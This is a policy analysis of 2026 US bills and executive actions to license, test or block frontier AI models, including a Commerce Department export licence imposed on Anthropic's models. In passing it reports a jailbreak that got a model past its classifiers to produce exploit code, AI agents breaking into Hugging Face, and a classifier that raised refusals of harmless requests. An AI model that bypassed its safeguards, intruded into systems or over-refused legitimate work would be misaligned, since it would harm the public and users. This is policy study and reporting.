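The industry stands to gain preemption of state laws from a federal law. A lab that has to satisfy only one set of rules saves money and needn't worry about what the next state legislature will do. Congress has found standalone preemption hard to grant. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act offered safety rules in exchange for preemption, an approach that at least one lab supported in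 outline. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes an OpenAI proposal from the same week to write state laws into a federal framework, which the company called "reverse federalism".

The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) judged that this could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said it would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject.

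The July bill is narrower but has no sunset. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It could be argued that existing laws would survive, since the bar applies to "new" obligations, but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. The auditing clause also covers any state requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "certification" or "other approval" before training or releasing a model. The bill would therefore leave AI labs unlicensed at the federal level and apparently forbid states to license them.

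The timing favours the labs too. ARI complains that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the rules for licensing IVOs would be due on 28 August. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, but if the Under Secretary granted one six months later, at the end of February 2028, the largest labs would have another year to retain an IVO. Its first report might not arrive until August 2029. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore disappear well before anything as demanding replaced it, though the gap for safety frameworks would be shorter, at one year.

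### The revisions of November 2026

The bill did not pass in the autumn, although Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led an appeal in September for House leaders to act immediately. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The updated version adds government assignment of evaluators, corrective orders, and federal minimum standards that states can exceed. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

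Assigning auditors addresses the conflict of interest at Boeing, and there is good experimental evidence for it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, but 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

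The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that assignment would be enough by itself. If a lab still negotiated the fee or could reject an evaluator it disliked, much of the old pressure would remain. A judgment about an AI lab's safeguards is also harder to recheck than a smoke measurement. And an official who assigns evaluators could send lenient ones to a favoured company and hostile ones to a critic of the president. Random selection from a list of qualified IVOs would make that harder.

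A federal floor would change the bargain more than anything else in the revision. States could keep or adopt stricter rules, and labs would still have to meet the federal minimum. This would answer the complaint that preemption would replace working state laws with an empty federal office, but it would also give labs less reason to support the bill, because they would lose most of what they were going to get in return. A floor might even let a state license AI labs, which the July text apparently would have prevented.

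### When a corrective order becomes a licence

Corrective orders would fill the gap between a critical report and an emergency suspension. How close they would bring the bill to licensing depends on what an official could order and when.

An order to fix a fault by a certain date or pay a fine is ordinary supervision. For example, officials might give a lab 60 days to improve the security of its model weights, during which it could keep training and selling models. If the order also barred the lab from releasing its next model until the work was done, the lab would need permission for that release, much as Wells Fargo needed the Federal Reserve's agreement before it could grow again. The restriction would apply only to that lab, and the government would have to find a deficiency first.

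The bill would become a licence in substance if every covered lab, whatever its record, had to obtain an assessment before each release and wait for officials to decide whether to issue an order. Calling the order "corrective" would not change that, just as the word "registration" does not in the Select Agent Program. The scheme would work like the drug law of 1938 if a lab could release its model after, say, 30 days without a decision, and like the law of 1962 if it had to keep waiting.

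Practice could move in the same direction without such a clause. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 June and its evaluator reports a serious weakness on 20 May. Under the July text, the lab could release on schedule and respond afterwards. If the law allowed corrective orders, the lab would risk having to withdraw a product customers were already using. Most labs would probably call the Under Secretary's office before releasing, and some would come to wait for an answer.

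## Bills that would let the government refuse an AI model

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Only a handful would let an official stop a lab from releasing a particular model. Congress had enacted none of those by December 2026, and those still pending will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their texts still matter because the next licensing bill will probably borrow from them, and small differences in wording determine whether an official can actually block a release.

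### Approval, testing and emergency stops

Suppose a lab wants to release a model on 1 June, and the responsible office has not reached a decision by then. If the law requires approval, the lab has to wait, as a drug company does. If the law only requires the lab to submit to testing, it can release the model once it has handed over what the testers asked for. Bad results may embarrass the lab, but they don't legally prevent the release. If officials have only an emergency power, the lab may not have told them about the model, and it can release the model until they find a danger and issue an order.

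A veto with a deadline gives the government more power than a testing requirement but less than an approval requirement. Officials can forbid a model's release only within a fixed period, as with new drugs under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

Approval is the hardest of these to legislate, because officials need a standard they can apply to every model. A testing law can take effect without a standard and may produce the evidence needed to write one. An emergency power requires the least administrative setup, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger, and an office that has never examined a model will often learn what the model can do from an accident.

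### A model bill with permit tiers

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete licensing bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, and offered it to any member of Congress who wanted to introduce it. According to the group's *Model Legislation* (2024), the bill's main parts included permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers.

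A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would issue licenses and sort AI systems into four tiers: low, medium, high and extremely high concern. Developers of low-concern systems would need no permit. Developers of medium-concern systems could train them without one, but would have to keep testing them during training, and stop and apply for a permit if they turned out to belong in a higher tier. Developers of high-concern systems would need permission both to train and to deploy them, and would have to satisfy the agency that their precautions were adequate. Makers of narrow tools, such as fraud detectors and weather models, could use a short form to get an exemption.

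The medium tier deals with a weakness of compute thresholds, which is that nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until training is under way. A lab that expected a modest model and got a dangerous one would have to come back to the regulator. The price is that the regulator may have to decide in the middle of a training run. A cluster of 25,000 chips that rents for $2 per chip per hour costs:

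25,000 × $2 × 24 = $1.2 million a day

If the agency took 60 days to review the application, the lab would pay $72 million for the cluster in the meantime. The loss would probably be smaller than that because the lab could use the chips for other work, but the agency's speed would matter more to the lab than it does to a company waiting to start building a reactor.

The emergency powers covered dangerous systems that already had a permit or had never needed one. The draft backed both the permit requirement and the emergency powers with civil and criminal penalties.

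Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, called the draft "a safety net for the digital age", according to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*. A forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes Politico Pro's report that the draft had no congressional sponsors. The Center produced another version, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025, but ran out of money and closed that year. Congress adopted neither version.

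### A 90-day veto for the Commerce Department

Mitt Romney and four other senators (in all, two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent) sponsored the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a budget of $50 million and up to 50 staff hired outside normal civil service rules.

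The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and accessible to users in the United States. A covered model also had to be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber operations. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to this definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

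A lab planning to deploy such a model would run an evaluation designed by the office and send the office the results with a written notice. The evaluation would compare the model with a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without it. Suppose 10 out of 100 volunteers can plan a step in making a chemical weapon using ordinary sources, and 14 can with the model's help. The model has raised the risk above the baseline, but the bill doesn't set a limit on the increase, so the office would have to set one in its scoring rubrics.

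The head of the office, an Under Secretary, could then review the model and prohibit its deployment if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The bill barred the office from requiring this evaluation for any other risk. A model that deceived its developers would pass unless the deception also raised one of the listed risks. This narrow scope probably helped attract Republican sponsors, and it meant that officials could at least begin to assess the risks with existing tests.

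The review had to end within 90 days of the office's accepting the notice, and the Under Secretary then had five days to announce a prohibition. A lab that lost could ask for a second review, which would take up to another 90 days plus five, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to respond. If every stage ran to its limit, the lab would wait:

95 + 95 + 90 = 280 days, or about nine months

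Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

These penalties are harsh, but the bill did not require labs to get a licence. It barred them from deploying a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but did not clearly bar them from deploying one still under review. A lab could arguably send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. The Under Secretary could still prohibit the model weeks later, which might work if it ran on the company's own servers but not if people had downloaded it. The Secretary could probably have created a waiting period by requiring notice, for example, 95 days before deployment, because the bill allowed regulations setting timelines for the lab's duties.

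A press release from Senator Angus King's office, *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, called the bill the first of its kind. Its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and Senator Mitt Romney, one of the sponsors, retired. The bill lapsed without a vote, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct in its entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

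### From a licensing framework to a testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal first proposed licensing in a framework published in September 2023. Developers would have needed a licence for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The oversight body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. But the framework was a one-page statement of principles, with no compute threshold, deadline, penalty or standard for how safe a model had to be.

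Two years later they introduced a bill that postponed the hardest of those questions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts to deceive the people in charge. The developer would get a report on the risks.

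The bill sets no pass mark for the tests. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. The plan would include recommendations on "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". The Secretary would update it every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal in effect reversed the order of their 2023 proposal by putting evidence before licensing. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended much the same order.

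Some of the definitions would cause problems if Congress later attached consequences to the test results. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Every chatbot does this occasionally, so testers would find such incidents in every model and would need another way to distinguish an ignored formatting request from an attempt to avoid being shut down.

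### How compulsory testing can work as a licence

Section 4(a) of the 2025 Act requires each developer to participate in the program and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials needed to carry it out, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying an advanced system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Violating either subsection carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. In the 2024 bill, $1 million a day was the maximum.

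The Act makes deployment illegal by default, as a licensing system does, but it does not provide for a decision to approve or refuse a model. On a natural reading, a lab that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed very badly on every test.

The Secretary could delay a release without refusing it. The Act doesn't define participation, specify when it is complete, or set a deadline for the tests. The Secretary can also ask for more material any number of times, as long as the material is necessary for the program. Suppose a lab hands over its model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April, but the department's tests will run until 1 June, and the department believes a lab has not participated until the tests are over. If the lab releases on schedule and a court later agrees with the department, the fine for those 61 days will be at least $61 million. Most labs would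 rather wait, or at least ask the department first.

The ban also applies to the person rather than the model, so a lab in dispute with the department over one system's training data might be unable to deploy any of its other systems that crossed the threshold. Since "deploy" includes selling or providing access, the dispute could affect models already on the market. The department would then have the kind of power over a company that a bank supervisor has over a bank, but the Act contains none of the procedures that protect banks, such as a formal hearing.

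A lab would have some good arguments in court. The program is to "offer" testing, which hardly suggests a power to withhold permission, and Congress asked for recommendations on licensing because the Act didn't create a licence. A judge might well order the department to stop demanding more. But litigation takes months, and the daily fine would give the lab a reason not to take the dispute to court.

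*Review* (2025), from the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, similarly found that the bill doesn't authorise the department to regulate developers, but that the duty to provide information, backed by penalties, makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to turn into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new money. That makes delay more likely, since a department with few testers would develop a backlog even if nobody there wanted to obstruct a release.

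As drafted, the Act could work as either a testing law or a licence, depending on how the Secretary acts. One added sentence would settle which. If the Act let a developer deploy 60 days after supplying the required materials, it would be a testing law with a waiting period, whereas it would be a licence if the developer could deploy only after the Secretary had certified the results.

The ban also has a gap, because "deploy" means to provide access outside the developer's custody. A lab could therefore use a model internally without breaking subsection (b). The department could still demand that model's weights, because the duty to participate starts earlier, once the developer takes steps to begin a training run.

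The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no later action. Parts of its approach have reappeared since. A 2026 U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title whose headings on the obligation to participate and the evaluation program match the bill's. Hawley wrote in The Washington Post in September 2026 that models should undergo mandatory testing before deployment for reasons of national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

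### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

The board would sit in the Commerce Department and set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

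Warner's July bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061), asked for less. It would require labs to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency their weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill would not require labs to get approval before release or to fix problems the agency found. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). Because the definition has no compute threshold, it would cover a small but dangerous model, but only if someone had tested the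 model.

The September bill was much closer to a licence, because the board could write binding standards as well as examine the model. As Roll Call describes it, a lab would have to give the board access but not apply for approval, so a lab that had met the standards could presumably release its model on day 46. The board could still give itself a veto by writing a standard that required labs to resolve every serious finding from its own tests before release, whereas a requirement to encrypt the weights, for example, would be ordinary regulation.

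A 45-day wait is half the 90 days in Romney's bill, but it would weigh more heavily on labs that release often than on others. A lab that released a new model every two months would have one under review by the board three-quarters of the time. The rule for updates would matter a great deal, because if every significant change restarted the wait, a lab might put off fixing a fault it discovered on day 40.

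Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest public offerings in history would really regulate themselves if it hurt their share price.

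The board would belong to a department whose head the president can fire, so an administration could use the board's power over every major release to reward friends and punish critics. Moving the judgement outside government brings back the problem of who picks and pays the judges, as the 737 MAX illustrates. Schatz's argument supports binding rules but doesn't show that this board should write them.

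Cruz's objection is also weaker evidence of the Senate's position than a vote would have been, because a single member can defeat a request for unanimous consent. Senators often make such requests knowing they will fail, to put an opponent on record. Warner promised to keep pressing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill had not become law by December.

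### The Senate talks of September 2026

Cruz was also negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risks from AI with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) set out the terms of a draft Senate bill, which two Senate aides and others close to the talks had described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care", meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.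 The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

The strength of the blocking power would depend on whether an order stayed in force while a lab challenged it in court, which the reported terms don't specify. If the order took effect at once and applied throughout the lawsuit, a lab could win after six months, when its model was already out of date. If the government had to persuade a judge before the order took effect, the lab could release the model in the meantime. In either case, the lab would not need advance permission to release a model, so the draft described a veto rather than a licence.

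The negotiators also disagreed about who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them, which is hard to reconcile with Cruz's preference for having people outside government judge the models. Preemption was also disputed. Cruz wanted federal law to replace much of what the states had done, while ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. The same two disputes shaped the FRONTIER Act in the House.

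The White House put little pressure on members of Congress to settle their disagreements. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. By September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any markup, the committee session at which members amend and vote on a bill, would have to wait until the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

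Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies for lunch that same day. The White House then released a statement, signed by the president and the executives, in which each company accepted responsibility for developing its own technology safely. The signatories added that it might make sense "over time" to turn the promised steps into law. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles but did not commit to any legislation. A senator who wanted binding rules therefore had to argue against voluntary promises made that day.

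In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her principles, Warner's bills and Klobuchar's condition suggest that leading Senate Democrats broadly agree that the government should examine models itself. They have been less clear about whether models should then need its approval.

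### Other proposals

Several other measures would give a government some power over AI models, though few of them would create a licence.

| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act (New York) | Require a state licence for high-risk advanced AI systems | Approval | Not enacted |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Require labs to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block some releases | Veto, with a challenge in federal court | Not enacted; the talks stalled in September |
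| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibition | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Emergency stop | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Not settled in detail; the proposal appeared as an outline in November | Depends on the statutory text | Not enacted |

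The New York bill, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel first introduced in 2023, is the only one in the table that is plainly a licensing law. A state can propose a licence without waiting for Congress, as this bill does, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would apparently have stopped New York from applying one to frontier models.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. They introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *The Framework Podcast* (Framework by Settra, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Such an incident is the best case for an emergency power, because the danger was already visible and somebody needed clear authority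 to act. It also shows the limits of that power, since the break-in happened before any official could have given an order.

Senator Bernie Sanders's superintelligence bill would go further than a licence in one respect, because a lab can't apply for permission to do something the law forbids outright. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would be hard to decide which systems the ban covers. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for instance, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match human performance across most tasks and could plausibly change itself in ways that escape human control. Experts could disagree for years about whether a given model fits that definition. A lab building a model that might fit it would want an official ruling before spending billions of dollars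 on training, and if the new department gave such rulings, the lab would in practice be asking for a licence.

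## The 2026 export licence for Anthropic's models and the White House review

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a federal licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. Congress had passed no law on the subject. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement by letter, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI. Over the next two months, officials held back a rival's model and wrote a review procedure that they declined to publish.

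### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let only chosen partners use it, for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. White House officials then argued for weeks about how strict the government's response should be. An early draft of the president's executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. That proposal had probably been dropped by 22 May, when Politico published a leaked draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the leaked draft nearly identical to the final text.

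Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

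The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order neither defines a covered model nor provides new money. It also warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract thieves.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from treating the voluntary framework as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Anthropic therefore couldn't have used the order to resist what the Commerce Department did next.

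### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration believed Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

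Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its main demand, quoted in News Times (2026), was that until further notice the company apply for an individual licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any foreign person anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and that Lutnick threatened criminal charges.

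Lutnick's order did not apply to American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. The department had never issued one this broad, and lawyers dispute whether export law allowed it.

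The government did not publish its evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including weaker Anthropic models and a Chinese one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with access to Amazon's report could easily check the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

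The government had reason to worry because Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, so anyone who defeated all of Fable's safeguards would have had Mythos's hacking skills. But Amazon's technique was far from doing that, according to Anthropic, and nobody had yet found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

Anthropic's main objection, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), was that no developer can currently prevent every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, labs would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. That seems right, and it means officials must have had some idea of which bypasses they would tolerate, but other labs had no way to find out which ones.

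### How the licence requirement ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported.

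Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Organisations listed in an annex to his second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could now use Mythos without a licence. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable stayed under the original order.

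On 30 June a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for restoring it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

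Anthropic announced more detailed promises the same day:

- Designated government partners would get early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- The company would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
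- It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, researchers at CAISI, the federal testing office, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick sent his first letter, and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

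The dispute began over two models, but the settlement resembles an entity licence because it placed duties on the company, some of them covering models it had not yet built. The settlement did nothing for Anthropic's customers, who had no notice of the shutdown and no part in the talks. Spencer Fane advises companies to rewrite their contracts to cover such shutdowns, because an 18-day suspension is longer than the brief outages that usually earn a customer a refund but shorter than those that might let it cancel.

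Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since older models could do the same work. A regulator could publish a scale like this and set the score at which a model must be taken offline, but the companies drafting this one would have their own models scored on it.

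### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and described a conversation in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

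OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order on Mythos. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called this a short-term step and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

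A White House official denied that anyone had given approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order as a bar on mandatory licensing, but its text only withholds authorisation for it.

### Gold Eagle and the August framework

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which ones need patches first. CyberScoop reported that Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) treated it as separate from the review of frontier models, which falls under a different section of the order.

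The two may have overlapped in practice. Three days after the announcement, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the labs had previously made. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays this account, which came from two unnamed people and describes Gold Eagle as the channel. The White House said participation was voluntary. If CNBC's sources were right, officials were controlling access before they had finished the framework for choosing trusted partners.

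The White House completed the framework by its 1 August deadline and reviewed it with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The public knows about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, with no single office in charge. They encouraged labs to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

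The 30 days of government access come before a lab gives the model to trusted partners, not before it goes on general sale. A lab that used all 30 days and then held a partner preview as long as OpenAI's would wait:

30 + 13 = 43 days

That is almost the same as the 45 days in Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

A review of nearly finished models comes too late to prevent accidents during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and "employees" can make only limited use of it, which might help a little. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff. If that is correct, the framework restricts internal deployment, which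 many proposals ignore. But the word could also refer to government employees, and nobody outside the process can tell which without the text.

### Small labs and open models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that the White House did not invite to the August meeting did not know the terms or the threshold. Semafor pointed out that they might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen. Smaller labs fear that the largest companies are shaping the rules in private, and that customers will prefer models the government appears to have approved.

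Most small labs would probably avoid the review, and the delay that leading labs face, because their models aren't advanced enough. But a lab that is catching up can't tell when its next model will cross the threshold, so it can't plan the launch. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models could be hurt more, because a competitor on the list of trusted partners may get a new model weeks before they do. About 20 companies got early access to GPT-5.6 in this way.

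The government has good reason to keep the NSA's test secret, because publishing it would show adversaries which abilities the government considers most dangerous and could help labs train their models to score below the threshold. This doesn't justify hiding who must be told what, how long a review takes, or how officials choose partners. The order classifies the test but not the framework. When asked why the framework was still private, a White House official said only that the government does not broadcast everything that is unclassified.

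The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. The Commerce Department could take Fable offline because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, but a restriction on public weights would do little, as with the leaked copies of LLaMA. That is a reason to examine open models before release, which the framework would not require.

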